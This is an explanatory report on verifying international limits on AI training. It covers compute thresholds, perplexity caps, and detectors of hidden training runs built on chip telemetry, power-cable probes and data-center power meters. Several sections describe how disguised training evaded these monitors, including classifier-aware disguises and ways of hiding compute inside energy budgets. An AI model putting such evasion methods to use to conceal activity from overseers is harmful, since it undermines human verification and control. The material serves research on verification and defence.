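Inference needs only the forward pass. The chips process all the tokens of a user's prompt together, much as they would in training, and then generate the answer one token at a time. They read the weights from memory again for each new token, so memory speed usually limits them more than arithmetic speed. Operators reduce this repeated reading by generating answers for many users at once, so that each read of the weights produces a token for every user.

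Training and inference tend to differ in their power use and network traffic. In training, thousands of chips calculate, exchange gradients and update their weights together, so the cluster's power use tends to rise and fall with each step. In inference, the load depends on when requests arrive, and each group of chips can work separately. Training also sends far more data between groups, because gradients take up hundreds of gigabytes while a generated token takes up a few bytes. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using this difference to restrict training by limiting the connections between groups. Heavy traffic within a group is weaker evidence of training, because large models need several chips for inference too.

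Training also needs more memory per weight. A common method stores about 16 bytes for each weight, including the gradient and the optimizer's running averages, while inference needs two or fewer. But full memory isn't a reliable sign of training, because inference servers fill their spare memory with saved calculations from users' conversations.

All these traces come from running the work efficiently. A developer hiding a training run could change them by training more slowly, for example by sharing gradients less often. Classifiers that recognize training when the operator cooperates may therefore miss a run that the operator is trying to hide.

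The number format is an even weaker clue. Chips can represent a number with 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and fewer bits make the work faster but less precise. Developers used to train mostly with 16 or 32 bits, because rounding can wipe out small adjustments to the weights, and often ran the finished model with 8 or 4. But *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) notes that the Chinese company MiniMax trained its M2 model in an 8-bit format. Operators can also run finished models with 16 bits, so an inspector who identified the format still wouldn't know whether the chips were training a model or running one.

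### Work that blurs the line

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference. Developers usually apply it after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that one attempt at a task near the limit of what OpenAI's o3 model can do could require generating more than a million tokens. If the grader reports only success or failure, the developer gets less than one bit of information from that attempt.

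Suppose a developer trains once on every token the model generates. Generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. But if the chips run at 5% of peak speed while generating and 30% while training, generation takes two thirds of the chip time. Developers also discard many attempts, which raises generation's share further. They can run generation on separate chips that need new weights only occasionally. Those chips would look much like chips serving customers, even though the training depends on their output.

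One version of fine-tuning takes less computation because the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The chips can then skip most of the weight calculations in the backward pass, so it takes about as much computation as the forward pass, and the groups have much smaller gradients to share. This is still training, but it is harder to detect.

Generating synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, is entirely inference, and it can even happen at a different company from the training. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's chips were only running inference, but the outputs helped a competitor's training.

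A large, steady computing load does not prove that a training run is under way, because ordinary inference can also use an enormous amount of computing. Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, and in one set of tests the evaluation group METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task. Inference takes a third as many operations per token as training, so a model has used as much computing in service as in training once it has processed three times as many tokens for its users as it did in training.

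A developer could also split a frontier run among sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. They expect developers to keep such runs in a few big data centers while no agreement restricts them, but think cheaters would spread them out under a ban. Today's training runs may therefore be a poor guide to what a forbidden run would look like.

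Shared data centers make a frontier training run harder to tell apart from other work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reports that SpaceX rents data center capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. The owner of a shared data center knows how many chips each customer has rented but not necessarily what they are running. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among others, including providers in other countries.

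### Where developers spend their computing

Most research computing goes to work other than the final runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026:

| Developer | Period | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
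| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, other research and unreleased models. MiniMax's share is particularly uncertain because about 40% of its estimated final-run spending was for one model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be at least 12.2%. These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

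Inference for customers takes another large part. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so inference made up 40% of the total. A developer that split its budget this way, and spent the same share of its research computing on final training runs as OpenAI did in 2024, would spend about 6% of its total computing budget on those runs. Current proportions may be quite different, since OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

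Inspectors would have to check many other users of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most resources probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest runs cloud services and recommendation systems.

Experiments are the hardest part of this mixture to regulate. Each may be far too small to matter, but together they can improve a frontier model by revealing a better training method or mix of data. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less computing for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, though developing GPT-5 probably took more in total. A limit on the computing used in any single run would miss these experiments. Limiting their combined computing would cover them, but inspectors would then have to decide which experiments contributed to which model, and ordinary research could exceed the limit.

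### Counting operations

The enrichment level is useful because it describes the product, it is closely related to the danger, and outsiders can measure it. For AI, governments have mostly used the number of operations used in training instead. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a "systemic risk", and imposes extra duties on its developer. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach the European threshold in about 33 days and the American one in 11 months.

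A threshold based on the number of operations is practical partly because developers can estimate the total before a run starts, so a regulator could require safety checks before the model exists. Large runs also need many specialized chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them easier to find than a new algorithm or dataset.

But the threshold measures the size of a run, not its purpose. Training a model to predict the weather could take as many operations as training one to find weaknesses in software. The American order partly accounted for this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. An operation count is closer to the effort that goes into enriching uranium than to the resulting enrichment level.

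A training run is also hard to check afterward. Inspectors can measure the enrichment level of a uranium sample, but a file of weights contains no reliable record of the operations used to train the model. Ansari finds that the American and European rules relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check them.

Better training methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. If methods became twice as efficient every year, a developer could match the results of a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run with 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations two years later. A fixed threshold would then miss models it was meant to cover.

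Some frontier training runs may already have been too small for a reporting rule to catch. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier. The American reporting rule would therefore have missed most of that year's Claude models if it had still been in force. McCandlish is in a position to know, though outsiders can't check the figures.

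Growing budgets have the opposite effect. Ansari reports that the computing used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold catches more and more runs that are no longer exceptional. One proposed remedy is to raise the European threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> and review it regularly. By McCandlish's figures, that would exempt most Claude models released this year. Baker and colleagues treat choosing a threshold as a separate problem from verification, because even a perfectly verified count of the computing used might not address the danger that led to the agreement.

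### Limiting perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed using a property of the model itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position *i* in a test text of *n* tokens, then

loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>n</sub>)

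perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2, and lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

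Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would cross a limit only after reaching a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. Eight days after his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more broadly for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Neither essay named an outside body to check compliance.

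Perplexity resembles an enrichment level more closely than an operation count does. A perplexity limit would still apply if a better algorithm reached it with a tenth of the computing, and an auditor could repeat the measurement after training. But the auditor would need to run the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and developers guard those weights closely. Perplexity also can't be read from a chip's power use or network traffic, so it wouldn't help inspectors find the training run.

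Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's losses and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw several problems with using it as a limit. One is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives a score of 149 for o3, whose loss is about the same. Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

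OpenAI's history suggests that pretraining is only part of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A perplexity limit would have restricted little during most of those three years, even though the models became much more capable. It would matter more now that pretraining is advancing quickly again.

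Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a limit, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35–75%). This suggests that a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The estimate may not apply to the leading companies' closed models, particularly if a limit led them to put more effort into other methods.

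Kaplan also objects that each company tests on its own code, so their scores aren't comparable. Developers divide text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. Comparability seems the easiest problem to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could create a shared test set fairly easily, and measuring the loss per character would remove much of the effect of different tokens.

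Cheating is a more serious problem, because a developer could disguise a powerful model by making it score badly, which isn't possible with highly enriched uranium. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model trained never to produce the letter "Z". It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, because the formula takes the logarithm of a probability of zero. Auditors would easily notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. They would need to examine the training data and code, and perhaps train the model further to reveal hidden abilities.

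A limit could also let unused improvements in training methods build up. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns in its reply that developers could spend the wait finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues add that someone could steal these methods, or a company could use them to catch up quickly once the limit was lifted or broken. They still support a perplexity limit because it would gain time, but they would prefer to combine it with restrictions on research into better pretraining methods.

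Kaplan's post suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies and using independent testers. These evaluators and testers could measure any model a company gave them, but they would also need a way to find out whether the company had trained a better one elsewhere.

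## Can chip readings and power measurements identify training?

A company that opens its known models to evaluators could still be training another one on different chips. To detect that training, a verifier needs evidence of what the chips are doing. Four studies from 2026 looked for it without reading the chips' memory. One used readings from inside the chip, two used a probe on its power cable, and one used simulated power data for a whole data center. Evidence gathered farther from the chip is harder for the operator to forge but contains less detail.

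### Readings from inside the chip

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and those made by NVIDIA constantly report data on their own condition, called telemetry. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings once a second: how busy the processor and its memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out of the chip. Collecting these readings doesn't slow the work down or reveal a model's weights or data.

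The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data center chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They disguised nearly half of the training runs.

A simple threshold would not have separated the three groups. When the researchers compared arithmetic with memory traffic on one GPU model, 101 of 286 non-training setups fell within the range for training. They therefore calculated 166 statistics from each 30-second stretch of readings, including how the readings changed over time and whether they repeated. They then classified each stretch with a random forest, a program that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics.

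The forest correctly classified 98.2% of the stretches from runs that were not used to build it. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. Its accuracy on ordinary work was also above 99% when it was tested on one GPU model and built with examples from only the other eight.

Most runs in this test were training, but training might be much rarer in a real data center. If only 100 of every 10,000 stretches were training, the forest would correctly flag about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 303 others, so only about one in four flags would be correct.

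Rahman and Tajdari also played both sides of a contest between an evader and a monitor. Over five rounds they devised 20 families of disguise and rebuilt the classifier after each round. Once they gave it examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. Real inspectors wouldn't have examples of everything a cheater might try, so the more useful test left one family out of the examples and measured how often the classifier detected it anyway:

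| Disguises left out of the examples | Training detected |
|---|---|
| Average, excluding those designed with access to the classifier | 95.2% |
| Average of all 20 families | 92.2% |
| Two families designed with access to the classifier | 87% and 43% |
| Training spread over several GPUs | At least 99.6% |

Given the low scores, a verifier would probably have to keep its classifier secret and replace it if it leaked. The multi-GPU result is the most relevant to frontier training, which needs thousands of chips. But none of the machines had more than eight GPUs, so the study has no direct evidence about large clusters.

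All of these results assume the readings are genuine. That is reasonable for a cloud company monitoring its customers, because the company controls the machines. A government inspecting another country's data center would receive its readings through the operator's software, which could replace them with a recording of permitted work. Much of the inspector's problem is therefore one of hardware security. Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would need a protected way to take the readings, a digital signature on the data sent to the verifier, and safeguards against anyone replacing the classifier.

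One of their checks suggests that an outside power meter could help detect some of the disguises. On a desktop computer, they compared the GPU's readings with those of a meter at the wall socket. The rest of the computer normally drew 68–80 watts during AI and scientific work. Some of the disguises raised this to 180–230 watts, which the GPU's readings didn't show.

### A probe on the power cable

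An operator's software can change what an outside probe measures only by changing the work on the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work such as sorting and copying data. The AI recordings covered 17 models with 4–21 billion weights.

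The random forest correctly classified 97% of recordings from AI models that were not used to build it. Labeling every recording "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies, and accuracy was still about 95% when only one reading in 256 was used, so a much slower and presumably cheaper instrument might be enough.

The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current during the optimizer update, a step that inference doesn't have. The forward and backward passes keep the chip's arithmetic units busy almost continuously. During the update, those units are mostly idle while the chip fetches each weight and its gradient from memory and writes the result back.

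The researchers measured this dip as

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the signal) / (median of the signal)

The depth is close to 0 during the forward and backward passes. In recordings of the hardest disguise, it was typically about 0.68, meaning the signal had fallen to about a third of its usual strength. An idle chip also draws little current, but its signal is mostly high-frequency noise, so the test also requires more than half of the dip's signal to be below 10 kilohertz.

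Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises. When they left each one out of the examples, the forest still detected at least 99% of training under three of them. It detected 48–88% under the fourth, and at least 98% when they added the test for the dip. The extra test also caused some new false alarms on recordings that the researchers had not used to tune it. The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69% on the models for which the study lists the slowdown, so a developer using one would need more chips or more time.

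It isn't clear how well such a classifier would work on someone else's chips. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single GPU, and their inference recordings covered prompt processing but not answer generation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested two versions of their classifier on new recordings made with the same type of GPU and a similar probe. One version classified all the prompt processing as training. The other rarely made that mistake, but it missed every part of one hidden training run. The new recordings came from a much smaller model and the equipment differed in some details, but inspectors would encounter similar differences.

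### Flagging whatever is undeclared

Kimpson's own method needs no examples of cheating. The operator declares what the chip will do, and the verifier records the chip's current while it does that. A program then flags any readings that don't resemble those recordings. In this study, the declared activities were processing prompts, generating text and sitting idle.

Across five ways of disguising training, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained it. Kimpson also ran the program continuously over a day of recordings in which short bursts of training were hidden among inference. The program detected all 188 bursts, usually within about three seconds.

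The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. One occurred in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour. A true rate of six false alarms an hour during inference would be consistent with the data. Even at one per 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A verifier could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a frontier training run should set them off on thousands of chips at once.

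The method also depends on honest recordings of the declared work. If the recordings included training, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of a fault, so the verifier would need to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with work known to be training. An accidental omission would be obvious, because the alarm would sound almost constantly while the undeclared work ran. The recordings would also have to cover several days, because a monitor using a reference from one short session wrongly flagged 29% of text generation from other days.

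An alarm from this monitor means the chip did something undeclared, which could easily be legal. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation.

Putting a probe on every chip in a 10,000-chip cluster would take about seven times as many devices as the IAEA has surveillance cameras worldwide. A random sample might be enough for large runs. If a hidden run used 1,000 of the 10,000 chips, 44 randomly placed probes would have a 99% chance of covering at least one chip in the run. But this works only if the operator doesn't know which chips have probes or can't move the training away from them.

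### Finding the rhythm of a whole data center

One meter on a data center's main power supply would be far simpler to install and protect than chip-level monitoring. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies whether such a meter could detect training from regular dips in power. In a large run, all the chips draw about 30% less power each time they exchange gradients, roughly once a second.

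The drops in power are visible from outside because they happen at the same time. The combined swing of 10,000 synchronized chips is 10,000 times that of one chip. If the chips varied independently, as separate inference servers tend to, the combined swing would be only about 100 times that of one chip, because random ups and downs partly cancel.

The rhythm of a real run isn't steady, though. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheated GPU or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. In the researchers' simulations, a test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those whose rhythm typically varied by 0.4 cycles per second.

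Their solution was a tracker borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of power data into 36 overlapping frames and measures the strength of 23 frequencies in each. It then finds the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency from each, according to the score

*V* = (1/*n*) × (total contrast − total steps)

*n* is the number of frames. The contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a frequency's power to the median power in that frame. A step is a move to a neighboring frequency from one frame to the next.

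If the strongest frequencies in three frames have contrasts of 2, 3 and 2, and the peak moves by one step in total, the path scores (7 − 1) / 3 = 2. In random noise, equally strong peaks might be 8 and then 10 steps apart, for a score of (7 − 18) / 3, or about −3.7. The tracker can therefore follow a slowly drifting rhythm while giving unrelated peaks low scores. The study classified scores above about 0.91 as training.

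The tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, even when the rhythm wandered by much more than 0.4 cycles per second. The researchers set the detection threshold using 200 simulated recordings of permitted work, so the 1% rate represents only two false alarms.

The meter could be fairly basic, but it would need to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the high and low phases of a one-second cycle canceled out, and detection fell to 32%.

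Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight kinds of disguise at a total of 46 settings. The tracker detected at least 95% of training in 43 of them. The strongest disguise, a variant tested separately, hid 73% of the five-minute windows. In a small experiment, a model with only 30 million weights needed 93% more computation to reach the same loss when trained under this disguise. At that rate, the month-long run described earlier would take nearly two months, but the increase could be quite different for a frontier model.

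### From five minutes to a full day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a compliant data center. If the windows were independent, the chance of a day without a false alarm would be less than 6%. To reduce the chance of any false alarm in a day to 0.1%, the verifier would have to raise the threshold until only about one in 288,000 windows triggered one, and the test would then miss more of the disguised training.

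Kimpson and colleagues instead combined evidence from many windows. They first calculated *p*, the share of windows from permitted work that score at least as high as the window in question. Each window then gets an evidence factor of

*e* = 1 / (2 × √*p*)

A score that only 1% of permitted windows would reach (*p* = 1%) gives a factor of 5, while one that half would reach (*p* = 50%) gives about 0.7. The verifier multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm if the product exceeds 1,000. A single window at the 1% level could not trigger the alarm on its own, but five in a row would multiply to 3,125.

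For permitted work the factor averages 1, so the product does not tend to grow. If the windows are independent, the chance that it ever exceeds 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. In the simulations, 3 of 2,000 permitted days caused a false alarm, close to that limit. A real data center might have a harmless rhythm that raised the score in every window. The errors would then add up, like those of a badly calibrated instrument at a reprocessing plant.

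Against the strongest disguise in the study, this test flagged 44% of 200 simulated runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For 25 of the 26 runs it missed, the evidence didn't grow on average, so this test would not have flagged them after a month either. The verifier is still in a fairly strong position if the simulations are realistic, because a developer using this disguise would have about a one in eight chance of escaping and would need nearly twice the computation.

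### Evidence from real data centers

That study used only simulated power data. The researchers based their model of training on published measurements, but they built the model of inference themselves and did not check it against recordings. They plan to measure real training on many GPUs but do not yet have the equipment. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured power ten times a second during training, fine-tuning and inference on H100 chips, but used a model to scale the results up to a whole facility.

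There is good evidence that the rhythm exists at full scale. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports power readings from racks of H100 chips during a large production training job. Its researchers worked at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, which gave them access to data that outsiders rarely get. The power swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, a wider range than the 0.3 to 1.7 that the tracker searches. The paper also reports that power use within a single data center can swing by tens of megawatts.

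Utilities can detect such patterns with meters outside the building. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior and the Need for Long Term Data Analysis* (Mishra et al., 2026) describes power swings at a data center substation on the network of Dominion Energy, an American utility. The swings appeared after a line failure and at first looked like grid instability, but a longer record showed that the data center's own load was rising and falling. It did so about 0.4 times per second, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of field evidence. Neither paper establishes that the computing was training, so the case can't be used to test the tracker's accuracy.

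Many grid monitors are already fast enough for the tracker. Cheerla says they usually report 30 or 60 times a second, and NASPI, a North American grid-measurement group, notes that engineers widely use them to detect swings at about 0.1–2 cycles per second. Access is the bigger obstacle, because most recordings from inside data centers are proprietary. Without them, an observer may be unable to explain a change in power draw. For example, Cheerla notes that a data center switching to backup power can look the same from the grid as one reducing its computing.

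The rhythm may also become fainter for reasons unrelated to arms control. Large power swings can damage generators and other equipment, so utilities have begun to limit them. Southern Company, another American utility, allows swings of no more than 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, which is 1% of the power of a one-gigawatt data center.

A verifier couldn't treat smooth power use as a sign of cheating, because companies also smooth it to limit peaks in demand. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes how the company smooths its power use during training. NVIDIA puts energy storage in the power supplies of its GB300 racks and reports that this can reduce peak demand on the grid by up to 30%.

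Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate energy storage large enough to flatten the load completely, and they acknowledge that such storage would defeat a meter on the grid side. The verifier could instead put a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. When the storage is inside the rack, as in NVIDIA's design, the meter has to be there too, which is much less simple for inspectors than metering the whole building.

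### What each method takes for granted

The methods are hard to rank by their detection rates, because each was tested on different work and depends on different things being true.

| Study | Measurement | Tested on | What the verifier must be able to count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own readings, once a second | Up to 8 GPUs | Readings that the operator can't forge |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the chip's power cable | One GPU | A secure probe, and examples that match the monitored chips |
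| Kimpson | Current in the chip's power cable | One GPU | A secure probe, and honest recordings of all declared work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power use of the data center | Simulated data | A secure meter, synchronized training, and no large energy storage between meter and chips |

For a cloud company checking its customers, the chip's own readings are the obvious choice, since they are free and already available. Between rival governments, outside power meters are more promising, because securing a meter is probably easier than securing every chip. The two kinds of evidence could also support each other, since an operator who forged the chip readings would have to make them match the building's power draw.

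Power measurements can't always distinguish training from other repetitive work. Kimpson and colleagues tested five non-training loads, including a repeating scientific calculation, a power controller that switches on and off, and inference requests arriving at regular intervals. Three classifiers flagged all five as training at least 97% of the time. A better classifier wouldn't solve this, because power data alone can't distinguish two jobs that produce the same pattern of power use. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as the operator's records or network traffic.

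Classifiers can miss asynchronous training, in which the chips don't keep in step. In a simulated asynchronous run, the same three classifiers detected between 47% and 100% of the training. Choukse and colleagues note that asynchronous methods can make training less accurate, which is one reason developers have preferred to keep their chips synchronized. If better methods removed that disadvantage, the tracker would become less useful even for detecting training that developers weren't trying to hide.

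An agreement that allowed fine-tuning or runs below a threshold would be even harder to enforce with these tools. The tracker would detect those runs because they also have a rhythm, but inspectors would still have to measure how much computing each one used.

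## Can inspectors verify how much computing was done, and on what?

To measure how much computing each job used, inspectors could draw up a computing version of the material balance. They would start from capacity, the most that a data center's chips could have done in a given period, and try to explain all of it:

capacity = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds

capacity = declared work + unused capacity + undeclared work

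A data center with 100,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second could perform about 3.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the former American reporting threshold, would use 3.2% of that capacity. Inspectors would have to account for about 97% of the capacity before they could rule out such a run.

Baker and colleagues call this kind of verification compute accounting. Past computing leaves no stock that inspectors can weigh at the end of the year, as they can with uranium, so they depend on records made at the time.

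Unused capacity is hard to check because even busy chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A chip may run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of its peak speed. Suppose a declared job could run at 35% of peak speed, but the operator says it managed only 30%. The job needs only six sevenths of its declared time. A hidden job running at 35% in the remaining seventh would use 5% of the data center's peak capacity, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year.

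Inspectors could expose this lie if they knew how fast the job should run when done efficiently, but Baker and colleagues list working that out as an open research problem. They also suggest checking whether the chips used more power than the declared jobs need.

### Why energy does not fix the number of operations

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much that power check could achieve. They describe a chip's power draw as

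*P* = *r* × *F* + *P*<sub>0</sub>

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* the energy each operation takes and *P*<sub>0</sub> the overhead, such as the power an idle chip draws. If *r* and *P*<sub>0</sub> were fixed, inspectors could subtract the overhead, divide by *r* and get the number of operations. But *r* depends on how the operator runs the work.

The researchers measured *r* on NVIDIA A100 chips. The number format mattered most, with 32-bit operations taking 13.5 times as much energy as 8-bit ones. The values being multiplied changed the energy by a factor of 1.88, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied values. Where the chip stored the data changed it by only 4%. Voltage could add another factor of about 1.5, but the researchers took that figure from general chip physics because they couldn't control the chip's clock speed. Across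 everything they measured, an operation took between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

A cheater can exploit this range by doing the declared work at the low end and using the energy saved for hidden work. Suppose inspectors know that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. Each operation could have taken between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the data, so inspectors have to accept a total based on 2.19. An operator who does the work at 1.10 saves 1.09 picojoules per operation, which is enough for two hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 picojoules each without exceeding that total.

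The uncertainty comes from the operator's choices, so a better meter or a longer measurement wouldn't resolve it. The researchers already assumed a perfect meter.

### How much a power record could miss

The study's main result is *β*, the largest amount of hidden computation that a power record can't exclude. It is a share of capacity, counted in the number format of the declared work. Hidden work needs both spare energy and spare chip time, so *β* is the smaller of these two limits:

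energy limit = *h* × (*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) / *r*<sub>hidden</sub> + Δ*P*<sub>0</sub> / (*r*<sub>hidden</sub> × *F*<sub>max</sub>)

time limit = (1 − *h*) × *γ*

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, and *r*<sub>high</sub> and *r*<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy it could plausibly use per operation. *r*<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy a hidden operation could use, Δ*P*<sub>0</sub> is the uncertainty in the overhead power, and *F*<sub>max</sub> is the chip's peak speed. *γ* is how many times faster the chip runs in the hidden work's number format than in the declared one.

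As declared work increases, a cheater can hide more energy use but has less time for undeclared computing. On the A100, the worst case occurs when declared work takes up 42% of capacity. The energy limit (0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26) and the time limit (0.58 × 2) are then both about 1.16. *β* can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

A real cheater might not reach 1.16. The calculation assumes that the operator can minimize the energy used for everything at once, and that hidden work uses as little energy as multiplying by zero, which computes nothing useful. The researchers therefore also ran honest and cheating jobs that used the same total energy. The cheating jobs hid up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. Even that would be far too much for enforcing a threshold, since 41% of the example data center's capacity is 13 times the 10<sup>26</sup> limit.

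Inspectors could reduce *β* by learning more or by making assumptions about the hidden work. In this table each row adds to the ones above it, and the last column applies the result to the 100,000-chip example:

| What inspectors know or assume | *β* | Hidden operations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work's number format | 1.16 | 3.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| The declared work's energy cost, from running it again | 0.34 | 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
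| Hidden work costs at least as much as two AI workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 | 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| The chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 | 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Under the strictest conditions, the power record could still miss 5.9% of capacity, nearly twice the threshold. If a trusted instrument also measured the overhead power directly, *β* would fall to 0.030, and the operator could hide about 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just under the limit.

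These yearly totals are only illustrations. An A100's peak speed in 16-bit work is about a third of the 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the example. The researchers also measured single chips, using the chips' own energy counters. They offer no formula for a whole facility, where the operator could spread declared work across the chips to hide as much as possible. An outside meter would also measure power used for cooling and voltage conversion, adding uncertainty.

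The lower values of *β* depend on information that inspectors can't yet get. When inspectors rerun the declared work, they measure the energy it uses at their own clock speed, which may differ from the operator's. If they don't know the operator's clock speed, *β* stays at about 1. An antenna near the rack might pick up the clock signal, but Kimpson and colleagues say no method is ready to deploy.

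The assumption about hidden work is also fragile because it is based on two versions of a single block from one language model. The researchers also consider assuming that a secret frontier run would have to use 16-bit numbers. Under that assumption, *β* is 0.66 if inspectors use only the meter and the declared format, or 0.23 if they also re-run the declared work. Newer chips may make this assumption less safe, since MiniMax has already trained a model in an 8-bit format.

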